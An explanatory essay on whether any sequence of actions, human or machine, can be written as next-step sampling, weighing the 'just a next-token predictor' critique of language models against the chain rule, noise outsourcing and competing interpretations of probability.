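# Can any behaviour be described as sampling from a probability distribution, and what would that show?

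## What is the claim, and how did it arise?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often say, usually as a criticism, that these programs "just predict the next token", where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that the programs do not think when they write, and are only "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quoted that line and attacked it in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in early 2026. A shorter reply, in use since at least 2022, is that human writers also produce one word after another, and someone who knew enough about a writer could attach a probability to each possible next word. According to this reply, if producing words one at a time, each with some probability,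 makes a program a next-token predictor, then the program's human critics are next-token predictors too.

This reply rests on a mathematical claim that isn't specific to language or computers. A person typing, a chess player moving pieces and a set of traffic lights each produce a sequence of actions from a fixed list. For any such process, one can define a second process that draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on what came before, and that produces every possible sequence with the same probability as the original. We will call this claim the equivalence. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) attribute it to an imaginary "optimist", who points out that a good enough next-token predictor can capture any distribution over sequences of tokens. Whether this answers the critic depends on what the critic meant by the phrase.

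### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model, a very large mathematical function, takes in the history, which is all the tokens so far, including the user's. It outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and together form the next-step distribution. A simple routine then samples from this distribution, which means it picks one token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. The routine adds the token to the history, and the model runs again on the longer history. This repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end.

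Suppose the history is "The train to Leeds was". The model might give "late" a probability of 0.5, "delayed" 0.3 and "cancelled" 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over everything else. If "delayed" is drawn, it is added to the history, and the model might then give "by" a probability of 0.6. The probability of the continuation "delayed by" is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, the model defines only the probability of a single next token, and the probability of a longer stretch comes from multiplying the probabilities at each step. Engineers call this way of generating text autoregressive because each step depends on the earlier ones.

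"Predict" is a slightly odd word for this loop. A weather forecast can turn out wrong because the weather arrives regardless of the forecast. When a chatbot writes a reply, there is no true next token for the probabilities to match, and whichever token is drawn becomes part of the text. The term comes from training, where there is a true next token.

### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

The phrase can describe a system that takes in a history and outputs probabilities for the next token. In this input–output sense, it fits every model that runs the loop above, however its makers trained it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the view, which he calls "an engineering fact" about language models. The description also fits a person at a keyboard, whose tokens are keystrokes. It still fits when the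 person goes back and revises, because each press of the backspace key is recorded as another token.

The phrase can also name a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. In the first and longest stage of training, engineers feed the model existing text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the usual target as the next-token log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Throughout this stage the history is real text rather than the model's own output, a set-up known as teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that the debate keeps confusing this set-up with the generating loop, even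 though the two can fail in quite different ways.

As a description of training, the phrase is only partly true of the chatbots that people use. After the text-prediction stage comes post-training, much of which consists of reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer, a person or a program scores it, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure doesn't compare the model's output with a true next token. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that post-training has changed the system's function, and they compare it with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy, so it is now a toy. They still count WD-40 as a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because the company never reworked it for that purpose.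 The comparison with Play-Doh seems fair, but it concerns what a language model is for, and post-training leaves the loop that generates the text unchanged.

Finally, the phrase can be a claim about mechanism, the internal steps that lead from history to probabilities. Harper's sentence is a claim of this kind, since he contrasts statistical guessing with thinking. The probabilities in the loop could come from a table of how often each word follows each other word, or from a long computation that works out where the sentence is heading. The loop looks the same from outside in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by examining the internal steps.

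The equivalence applies only in the input–output sense. The retort "so do you" therefore defeats the argument that a system cannot be thinking because it emits tokens one at a time from a distribution, since the same description fits people who are thinking. It does not answer a critic who has separate grounds for believing that a language model's internal processing is shallow.

### From letter counts to parrots

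The mathematics of such sequences began with a quarrel about free will, which Hayes (2013) recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain*. In 1902 the Moscow mathematician Pavel Nekrasov argued that voluntary acts are independent of one another, like separate throws of a die. He believed that the law of large numbers (averages settle down as observations pile up) holds only for independent events. Since crime statistics obey the law, he inferred that the acts behind them must be free. Andrei Markov, a mathematician in St Petersburg, thought this was an abuse of mathematics. From 1906 onwards he proved that the law also holds for many kinds of dependent events, and Nekrasov had to withdraw his inference.

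In 1913 Markov applied his theory to the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He ignored spaces and punctuation and sorted the letters into 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. If neighbouring letters were independent, there would be about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels. Markov counted 1,104. His counts give the simplest kind of next-step distribution, in which the chance of a vowel is about 0.13 after a vowel and about 0.66 after a consonant. He wanted to test his theorem, and Link observes in *Traces of the Mouth* that he did not comment on what the numbers meant for language.

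In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Hayes explains that the state can include more of the past, but the number of states then grows exponentially. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated any source of messages as a process that produces symbols one by one, with probabilities that depend in general on earlier symbols. His examples included written English. He then built imitations of English by hand, using random-number tables, frequency tables and letters taken from books opened at random. Letters chosen with equal probability gave gibberish. When each letter depended on the previous two, the result included strings such as "IN NO IST LAT WHEY". When each word depended on the word before it, the result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this",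 which Shannon found not at all unreasonable.

Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would represent such a source satisfactorily. He based this judgement on samples, and it concerned approximation, whereas the equivalence between behaviour and sampling is exact. He also set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and nothing in the paper depends on what happens in a writer's head. His experiment on human guessing came later, in 1951.

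The derisive use of the idea is much more recent. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, for a system that strings words together without grasping their meaning ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Grzankowski and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate charge, because a system that predicts words might, in principle, also use them with meaning, and actual parrots copy sounds rather than predict words.

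Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the reply. On 4 December 2022, four days after his company released ChatGPT, he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Weil (2023) reported the tweet and Bender's irritation in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender in New York magazine. In the passage, reproduced in Languagehat's *linguist vs chatbots*, Bender rejects the idea that people merely spit out words by probability, and says this move comes up remarkably often. On 5 December, a user of Birdwatch (2022), Twitter's programme for reader corrections, wrote more carefully that nobody can rule out that people, too, predict the next word from the words they have seen.

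Altman's tweet is too short to contain an argument, and readers can take it in several ways. It might mean that human speech, like any sequence, has next-step probabilities. This is true but not very interesting, and it is the only reading that the equivalence supports. The tweet might also mean that brains work by predicting words, which is a hypothesis for neuroscience. Or it might mean that human understanding amounts to no more than what the parrot has, which is presumably the reading that annoyed Bender.

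For her article in The Argument, Piper ran GPT-2, an old model that has had only the text-prediction stage of training, on her laptop and typed in "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented material in the style of a history textbook rather than answering, because in ordinary text a fragment like that is seldom followed by just a name. Today's chatbots answer the question, and Piper attributes nearly all of their intelligent behaviour to the later stages of training. A commenter replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. Both can be right, because Piper was talking about the training objective and the commenter mostly about inputs and outputs.

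One of her examples shows how easily the senses can be confused. She asks how a chatbot could write deliberately surprising text on request if all it did were produce the most likely next token. But the history includes the request, and after a request for something unexpected, an unexpected word is likely. The example is therefore consistent with the input–output description, though it is evidence against the cruder picture of a program that always continues with whatever is most common.

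### Scott Alexander's levels argument

Some of Piper's readers accepted her points about post-training but replied that it only adds layers on top of a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander responded to this objection in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the objectors confuse levels of optimisation, and that people and language models match at each level.

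At the outermost level, evolution designs people by selecting for survival and reproduction, and companies design language models for profit. Neither evolution nor a company can build in everything the learner will need. A genome is too small to store the vocabulary of a person's native language or the face of their mother, and programmers gave up trying to enter knowledge by hand. Both therefore supply a procedure for learning from experience.

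That procedure is the next level. Alexander says the most powerful one in the brain is predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. He calls this similar, but not identical, to training a model to predict the next token.

Knowing about tigers helps in predicting what a tiger will do, so a learner under pressure to predict ends up with a model of the world and ways of reasoning about it. These need not resemble the pressure that created them. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a person working through a sum is not thinking about sex, and a monk can use his brain to take a vow of celibacy. Likewise, a child may learn addition partly because it correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later the child just adds. Alexander sees no reason to describe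 a language model's arithmetic any differently.

The underlying machinery is strange in both language models and brains. Alexander's example for models is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. For the brain, Alexander cites research that describes location-tracking cells in terms of doughnut-shaped structures in many dimensions. The line-break finding covers one narrow task, but it is direct evidence about mechanism, and the mechanism is very different from looking up which token usually follows which.

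He concludes that a language model is a next-token predictor at the same levels at which a person is a predictor of sense data, and that the model is something more at the levels where a person is. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that people do more than predict, because they have motives for what they say, and they generate words and evaluate them before saying them. Another reader stressed that the essay does not argue that language models are intelligent or conscious, only that "it's just a next-token predictor" has no bearing on whether they are.

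People often cite Alexander's argument and the equivalence together, but they have little in common apart from their target. His argument is about how brains and models came to be as they are, so it depends on facts about them. If neuroscientists abandoned predictive coding, his comparison would lose its middle level, but the equivalence would be unaffected. The equivalence also covers dice and traffic lights, which never learned anything by prediction and which fall outside Alexander's argument. His argument is open to being undermined by evidence, but it reaches a conclusion about thinking, which the equivalence does not because it depends only on what is true of any sequence.

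### The equivalence, step by step

Bachmann and Nagarajan state the result as a "Fact" about a predictor that receives the start of a text and produces the rest. The same reasoning applies to any actions that one can list. Premises 1 and 2 below are assumptions about the process, while premises 3 and 4 are mathematical and can be proved briefly.

1. A process produces sequences of tokens, and each token comes from a fixed list.
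2. Given the history at the outset, every sequence that the process could produce has a definite probability. (If the process always does the same thing, one sequence has probability 1.)
3. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence equals the product of its next-step probabilities, each conditional on everything before that step.
4. A sampler that draws every token from those same next-step distributions produces each sequence with a probability equal to that same product.
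5. Therefore the sampler and the process have the same distribution over sequences.

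## Why can any sequence of actions be written as next-step probabilities?

The chain rule and the step-by-step sampler (premises 3 and 4 of the argument) need nothing beyond the definition of conditional probability. Take a commuter, Nadia, who drinks either coffee or tea every morning and then either walks to work or takes the bus. Her four possible mornings have these probabilities:

| | walk | bus | total |
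|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| tea | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The probability that she walks, given that she had coffee, is the share of coffee mornings on which she also walks. That is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. Given tea, it is 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4. A conditional probability is always the probability of both things together divided by the probability of the thing we take as given.

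We can build a sampler that picks coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. It then picks "walk" with probability 2/3 after coffee and 1/4 after tea. It produces coffee and then a walk with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is the entry in the table. The other three entries also match (0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3). They all match because the sampler multiplies by the same numbers we divided by, such as the 0.6 we used to get 2/3.

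### The proof for finite sequences

Write a₁, a₂, a₃ for the actions in a sequence. The probability of an opening, such as P(a₁, a₂), is the sum of the probabilities of all the full sequences that begin that way. The next-step probability of a₃ after that opening is the ratio P(a₁, a₂, a₃) / P(a₁, a₂). Multiplying the next-step probabilities for three actions gives

P(a₁) × P(a₁, a₂) / P(a₁) × P(a₁, a₂, a₃) / P(a₁, a₂).

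Each numerator cancels the denominator that follows it, and only P(a₁, a₂, a₃) remains. The same cancellation works for a sequence of any finite length, which gives the chain rule. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) derive it in *Large Language Models* by splitting off the last token, then the last token of what remains, and so on back to the start.

After any given opening, the next-step probabilities add up to 1, because every continuation begins with exactly one of the possible next actions. They therefore form a distribution from which a sampler can draw each action. The sampler produces every sequence with a probability equal to the product above, which is the probability that the original process gave it. The two distributions over sequences are therefore identical, and no statistical test on the finished sequences could distinguish the sampler from the process.

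Sequences can differ in length if the list of actions includes an end marker, as it does for language models. If an opening has probability 0, the ratio becomes 0 / 0. Suppose the list also includes "juice", which Nadia never drinks. The sampler never has to choose a journey after juice, so any distribution will do there. Several samplers can therefore match the same process while differing in what they would do after a history that never occurs. In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) state that every next-token model defines a distribution over sequences when run repeatedly, and that every distribution over sequences comes from some such model. The match is one-to-one only if every sequence has positive probability, which they assume for convenience. That assumption fails for Nadia because she never drinks juice, so no record of her mornings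 can show how she would travel after drinking it.

Taking logarithms turns the product in this identity into a sum. So, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* points out, maximising the log-probability of next tokens amounts to maximising the log-probability of whole documents, if we ignore how much computation the probabilities require. The identity doesn't settle whether training can achieve this in practice, which Bachmann and Nagarajan dispute when they discuss the "chain-rule-of-probability defense" of next-token prediction.

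### The order of the factors is a choice

The proof also works if we start with an action that happened later. Nadia walks on half of all mornings. She drinks coffee on 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 of her walking mornings and on 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 of her bus mornings. A sampler that picks the journey first and then the drink gives coffee and a walk with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and coffee and the bus with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other entries in the table also stay the same.

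The factorisation is therefore no evidence about the order in which Nadia decides things, because three different mechanisms can produce the same table. She may pick her drink first, and coffee then puts her in the mood for a walk. Or she may decide the night before to walk, and make coffee because she will need it. Or neither decision may affect the other. Suppose she sleeps badly on half of all nights. After a bad night she always has coffee, and she walks with probability 3/4 to wake herself up. After a good night she has coffee with probability 1/5 and walks with probability 1/4. Once we know how she slept, knowing what she drank does not help us predict whether she walks. The probability of coffee and a walk is then 0.5 × 1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.4, as in the table, and the other three entries match too.

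The chain rule works for any order of the actions, and ten actions have 3,628,800 possible orders. Software that feeds pictures to a language model has to choose an order, because it flattens a grid of pixels into a single line. Text can also be composed in a different order from the one it is read in. A comedian might think of the punchline first and then write the build-up. The finished joke still has valid left-to-right probabilities, even though its opening words depended on the punchline.

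A program can work like the comedian. Most current language models generate text from left to right, but Baptista and colleagues also describe diffusion language models, which start from noise and remove it in stages to produce a whole block of text. Such a program still gives each finished text some probability, so there are left-to-right next-token probabilities that would reproduce its output exactly, even if nobody could compute them in practice. In the input–output sense, then, some next-token predictor matches a diffusion model too, so comparing inputs and outputs can't tell us which kind of program wrote the text.

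### Endless sequences, fixed routines and continuous movement

If a process never ends, we can't compare its sequences one at a time. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, each endless sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, because every toss halves the probability. We can instead give probabilities to finite opening sequences. Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949 that a distribution for the first step, together with a next-step distribution for every finite history, determines exactly one distribution over endless sequences.

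To use this theorem, we work out the endless process's next-step distributions from its finite openings and give them to a sampler. Every finite opening then has the same probability under the sampler as under the process. Since only one distribution over endless sequences fits those next-step distributions, every other event also has the same probability under both. This includes events that no finite record could settle, such as Nadia one day giving up coffee for good.

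The easiest case is a process with no randomness. British traffic lights go from red to red-and-amber, then to green, amber and back to red. At each step, the next-step distribution gives the next signal probability 1 and everything else 0. Calling this "sampling" is strange but legitimate, even though only one outcome is possible.

A continuous movement, such as an arm reaching for a cup, is harder to describe this way because it has no next position. There is always another instant between any two, so the chain rule can't be applied until the movement is divided into steps. Video already does this. Baptista and colleagues describe how a camera records a scene as a sequence of frames at a fixed rate, and how software often discards some frames to save memory. Only time has to be divided. The positions can remain exact measurements because the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem allows continuous values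 at each step, though the next-step distribution is then typically a curve rather than a list of probabilities. The equivalence is exact for the recorded steps, but the description omits anything that happens entirely between them, such as a brief tremor.

Even text can be divided into steps in more than one way. Baptista and colleagues illustrate the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with the string "abcababc", which has eight letters. The most common neighbouring pair is "ab". Replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc" with "e" then gives "ede", which has three symbols. If each text has exactly one encoding, re-encoding keeps the probability of each text the same but changes the next-step probabilities. The chance of "c" after "ab" is a different quantity from the chance of "d" after "e", so a next-step probability depends partly on how someone chose to divide the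 text.

### Any sampler can be a fixed rule with outside noise

Probabilities can also be translated back into a fixed rule applied to a random number. Suppose a number u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After coffee, someone walks if u is below 2/3; after tea, they walk if u is below 1/4; otherwise they take the bus. The rule is deterministic and all the chance is in u, but the journeys still have the right probabilities. A second random number can pick the drink in the same way.

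Mathematicians call the general result noise outsourcing, or the functional representation lemma. *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling* (2021) uses a form in which the output equals a fixed function of the input and one uniform random number. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) states it with noise from the bell curve, and explains that any continuous noise would work because a fixed function can convert one kind into another. This version covers finite lists, real numbers and practically any other data used in applications. The noise is independent of the input, so it carries no information about what came before.

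*Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gives an explicit way to construct the function. The function takes an independent random waiting time for each possible action, drawn from the exponential distribution. It divides each waiting time by the action's probability and chooses the action with the smallest result. Dividing by a smaller probability makes the waiting time longer, so likelier actions are chosen more often, and each is chosen with exactly its own probability.

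Language-model software can use the same rule. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes the Gumbel-max trick, in which a program adds a separate random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. This is Li and El Gamal's recipe after taking logarithms and reversing the sign. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) writes each token as a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and the outside noise. Researchers can also reuse the noise. *Gumbel Machine* recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise, so that the new version stays close to the old one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) replays noise for a similar purpose, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers it from existing text to work out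 how a sentence would have read with an altered model.

The answer to such a question depends on which fixed rule we choose, and the distribution does not determine the rule. Suppose Nadia had tea and took the bus. Would she have walked if she had drunk coffee? Under the rule with a single u, the tea and the bus imply that u was at least 1/4. She would have walked after coffee if u was also below 2/3, and given that u was at least 1/4, the probability of this is 5/9. Now change the rule so that it uses one random number after coffee and a separate one after tea. Her mornings have the same probabilities as before, but the answer becomes 2/3, because the number used after tea is independent of the one used after coffee. We could not tell the two rules apart from any record of her mornings, however long, because she never has both drinks on the same morning.

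We also can't tell from a distribution whether a process is truly random. The noise might come from radioactive decay, from a pseudorandom generator (a deterministic calculation whose output looks random), or from unrecorded details such as how Nadia slept. All of these could produce the same distribution over recorded sequences, so a person can accept the equivalence and still insist that human choices are nothing like rolls of a die. The lemma guarantees that a suitable noise variable exists mathematically, but this gives us no reason to expect a corresponding part in the brain. Nekrasov tried to infer free will from the regularity of crime statistics, and inferring its absence from the existence of next-step probabilities would be no better justified.

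### Processes that respond to observations

Chess players react to their opponents' moves and chatbots to what users type. To cover such cases, we put the observations into the history along with the actions. If o₁ and o₂ are observations and a₁ and a₂ are actions, the chain rule gives

P(o₁) × P(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂),

where the bar means "given". The factors for observations describe the surroundings, and the factors for actions describe the agent. In reinforcement learning, a rule that supplies the action factors is a policy. Many textbook policies look only at the current state of the environment, which is enough if that state contains everything relevant from the past.

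The computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses the general form in his theory of artificial agents. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent is a rule from the whole history to its next action, and the environment is a rule from the history and that action to the next observation and reward. Given both rules, the chain rule and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem give a single distribution over the whole interaction, even if it never ends. Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, AIXI, always takes an action that maximises its expected reward, so its policy puts probability 1 on one action at each step.

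A policy contains more information than the distribution of observed sequences. Nadia would presumably have different mornings in Bergen and in Cairo, and a single policy could account for both because it covers both rain and heat. A policy can also be defined when the observations have no distribution. Mohri and colleagues study repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks every move to make the player fail. The whole match has no probability until someone specifies how the opponent behaves, but the player's next-step distributions still exist.

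Their results also show that a player can gain from real probabilities. In one scheme, the player predicts the opponent's next move from past counts, giving each move a probability of one plus the number of times the opponent has played it, divided by the number of possible moves plus the number of rounds so far. If the opponent has played rock four times, paper twice and scissors once, rock gets (1 + 4) / (3 + 7) = 0.5. Always making the best reply to such predictions is a deterministic rule, and Mohri and colleagues prove that for any prediction model there is some game in which an opponent can exploit this indefinitely. If the player instead draws a reply at random, with better replies more likely, the average shortfall compared with the best single move in hindsight shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Noise outsourcing does not remove this advantage, as long as the opponent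 cannot see the noise in advance.

The format extends beyond text to physical movement. *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats controlling a walking robot as the same kind of problem as predicting words. The researchers trained the type of network used for language on sequences of sensor readings and movements. For each token, the network predicts the next token of the same kind, which let them include incomplete recordings, such as YouTube videos of people walking, which contain no motor commands. Their other data came from motion capture and earlier robot controllers. The model let a full-sized robot walk in San Francisco without any training there, and the method transferred to the real world even with only 27 hours of walking data.

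By the chain rule, walking has next-step probabilities once it is divided into time steps. The discovery was that a network could learn useful ones from 27 hours of data, which the chain rule gave no reason to expect.

### Conditional on what?

Every next-step probability depends on which parts of the history we include. If we know only that Nadia has just finished a coffee, the probability that she will walk is 2/3. If we also know that she slept badly, it is 3/4, and if we know that she slept well, it is 1/4. All three probabilities are correct. Five out of six coffee mornings follow a bad night, so averaging over the two kinds of night gives 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3.

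The equivalence still holds if the sampler ignores her sleep. Sleep is a hidden state and isn't part of the record of drinks and journeys, so the sampler still reproduces that record exactly. But the equivalence can fail if the sampler ignores part of the record itself. For example, a simplified traffic signal might repeat the cycle red, amber, green, amber. If the history includes only the latest light, red and green each follow amber half of the time. A sampler with those probabilities will sometimes show red, amber and red again, which the signal never does. If the history includes the last two lights, every step is certain. The proof therefore requires the whole recorded past, or at least everything in it that affects the next step.

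*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an example from language. A passage begins with the sentence "We went to a nearby bar." Once that sentence is out of range, a predictor that sees only the latest few words may continue with a three-course menu. The paper offers two ways to model the connection. Early words can affect much later ones directly, or each document can have a hidden context that shifts the word probabilities throughout. A hidden context can also make early words informative about later ones. In Nadia's case the hidden context is her sleep, and once we average over it, her drink becomes informative about her journey, although neither influences the other.

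Much of the argument about language models shifts between probabilities conditioned on different histories. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, a paper from May 2026, distinguishes the full process that produces a text, the text-only marginal of that process, and the model's own distribution. A marginal is the distribution you get by averaging over everything left out. When a nurse who has just read 39.2 on a thermometer types "The patient's temperature was", the next entry is almost certain to be 39.2 in the full process, which includes the thermometer. In the text-only marginal, which covers all notes that read the same up to that point, the probability spreads over many temperatures. The model's own distribution approximates the text-only marginal more or less well.

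The equivalence applies to all three, but they are different distributions. A model that matched the text-only marginal perfectly and saw only the text would still write a plausible temperature instead of the true one. This limits the retort "so do you". The nurse's next word does have a probability given what she has seen, but a text-only model's probabilities aren't conditioned on the thermometer reading. Connecting the thermometer to the model would add the reading to its history and so change the comparison.

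It isn't obvious what the text-only marginal is, either. Baptista and colleagues suggest defining the distribution of text by all the text currently available on Earth. Taken literally, this would give the next word a probability of 1 after most long passages, because they occur only once in that collection. The definition works as an idealisation if we treat existing texts as a sample of what people might have written. Developers also train on only some of the available text. Baptista and colleagues report about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, a model family from Meta, against a median estimate of 3,100 trillion for all human-written text on the web. Developers filter the text they do use, which shifts the distribution again.

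### What the proof takes for granted

The equivalence holds without exception only because it assumes the following:

- **A fixed list of actions, taken in steps.** Someone who coins a new word seems to escape the list, but not if the tokens are letters. For other behaviour, the list may need an entry for "anything else", and the description is then silent about what the person did.
- **A chosen history.** It has to include whatever in the recorded past affects the next step. It may leave out hidden states, at the price of probabilities that describe an average over them.
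- **A distribution to begin with.** The chain rule converts the probabilities of whole sequences into next-step probabilities and back, but it does not supply any. Nadia has hers because the table stipulates them. With a real commuter, one could count mornings, as long as her habits stayed the same. A person writing a letter, with a particular past and in a particular mood, is in that exact position only once, and there is nothing to count.

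## What does a probability mean for one person's next act?

Suppose a firm in Bergen offers Nadia a job and gives her until Friday to answer. She has never had such an offer and will never face this one again in the same circumstances. Her brother says there is a 70 per cent chance that she will accept. The mathematics of probability doesn't determine what would make his number correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that the axioms let us work out further probabilities from those we already have. Apart from giving 1 to what must happen and 0 to what cannot, they leave the starting values open.

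Philosophers have interpreted probability as how often something happens, as a physical tendency, and as somebody's degree of confidence. Suppose a distribution P gives a probability of 0.7 that Nadia will accept. The interpretation we use determines whether the sentence "Nadia samples from P" is true, and even whether it is about Nadia.

### How often it happens

On the simplest frequency view, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of actual cases in which it occurs. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its probability of heads was either 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Nadia decides only once, so the frequency of acceptance is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she doesn't. On this view, she "samples from P" only if P gives probability 1 to whatever she does, so her brother's probability of 0.7 is wrong either way.

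To interpret the 0.7 as a frequency, we have to count other people, and it isn't clear which ones. Perhaps 70 per cent of people accept when they get an offer from abroad, but only 40 per cent of those with elderly parents nearby do, and 85 per cent of those who have already learned some of the language. Nadia belongs to all of these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Making the group more specific doesn't solve it, because each detail we add shrinks the group. The equivalence conditions on the whole recorded history, and long before we have included all of it, Nadia is the only person left and the frequency is again 0 or 1.

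Richard von Mises defined probability as the proportion that an endless series of trials settles towards, so he held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. By his standard, "Nadia samples from P" is meaningless too. Other frequentists ask what the proportion would be if the trial could be repeated endlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is far-fetched even for a coin, which would have to survive infinitely many tosses without wearing out. Nadia would also remember her earlier answers, so her second trial would have a different history from her first.

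Frequencies are more useful to someone who predicts many people's behaviour at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across many simultaneous predictions, although they can't solve it for one individual. That may be enough for an insurer, but not for Nadia's brother, who wants to know about her in particular.

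Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other accounts of probability face versions of the same difficulty. He suggests that probability is fundamentally conditional, so we should always speak of the probability of one thing given another. This fits the equivalence, in which every next-step probability depends on a history. But Nadia's brother still has to choose which facts about her to use.

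### A tendency in the situation

In 1910 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that a die has a "would-be", a tendency he compared to a person's habit. Karl Popper developed a similar idea in the 1950s, partly to make sense of statements like "this radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years". Philosophers call such tendencies propensities. Some say that only repeatable set-ups have them, while others say that a single occasion can have one too. On the second view, the whole physical situation on Friday morning, including the state of Nadia's brain, might have a propensity of 0.7 to lead her to accept.

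"Nadia samples from P" would then be a claim about the world, true or false regardless of what anyone believed. Of the readings considered here, this one gives the retort "so do you" the most substance, but it is also the hardest to check. If Nadia accepts, her tendency to accept could have had any strength above zero. Donald Gillies objects that statements about single-case propensities are untestable, and Christopher Hitchcock complains that calling a property a propensity tells us very little about what it is.

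The tendency might also turn out to be 1 or 0. David Lewis held that chances between 0 and 1 are incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If determinism is true and Lewis is right, Nadia is a sampler only in the sense that traffic lights are.

Propensities are also hard to reconcile with the fact that next-step probabilities can be multiplied in any order. Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that an ill patient may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive test has no tendency to have come from an ill patient. Coffee might likewise dispose Nadia to walk to work, but her walk can't dispose her to have drunk coffee half an hour earlier. The probability of coffee given a walk is still 0.8 in the earlier table, and a sampler that picks the journey before the drink will still reproduce her mornings, but that 0.8 isn't a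 propensity. Someone who thinks propensities are the only real probabilities should deny that this sampler describes what she is doing, even though its output has the right probabilities.

Lewis himself based chances on the overall pattern of events. He took them to be the probabilities in the theory of the universe that best combines simplicity, informativeness and a high probability for what actually happened. Carl Hoefer extends the idea to patterns that need not follow any law of nature, such as the punctuality of trains. Barry Loewer argues that chances of this kind can coexist with determinism. A probability of 0.7 for Nadia could then be objective, but it would come from a large pattern that includes her decision, and it might not measure the strength of anything in her.

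### Somebody's degree of belief

On the third reading, the 0.7 measures her brother's confidence, or degree of belief, that she will accept. A traditional definition uses betting. His degree of belief is 0.7 if 70p is the price at which he would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 when she accepts. Her boss, who has seen her turn down promotions, might put the price at 40p.

The brother and the boss can each be consistent. It would be inconsistent, for example, to price a bet on acceptance and a bet on refusal at 40p each, because someone could buy both for 80p and collect £1 whatever Nadia did. Bruno de Finetti, who championed this reading, recognised no rational constraints on a person's probabilities beyond avoiding such guaranteed losses and updating properly on new evidence. His theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the brother's probability to the boss's.

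If P is the brother's degree of belief, "Nadia samples from P" is a claim about what he believes. A sampler built from his beliefs would accept the job in about seven runs out of ten, and one built from her boss's beliefs would accept it in about four. Nadia's single answer can't establish which sampler is the better copy of her.

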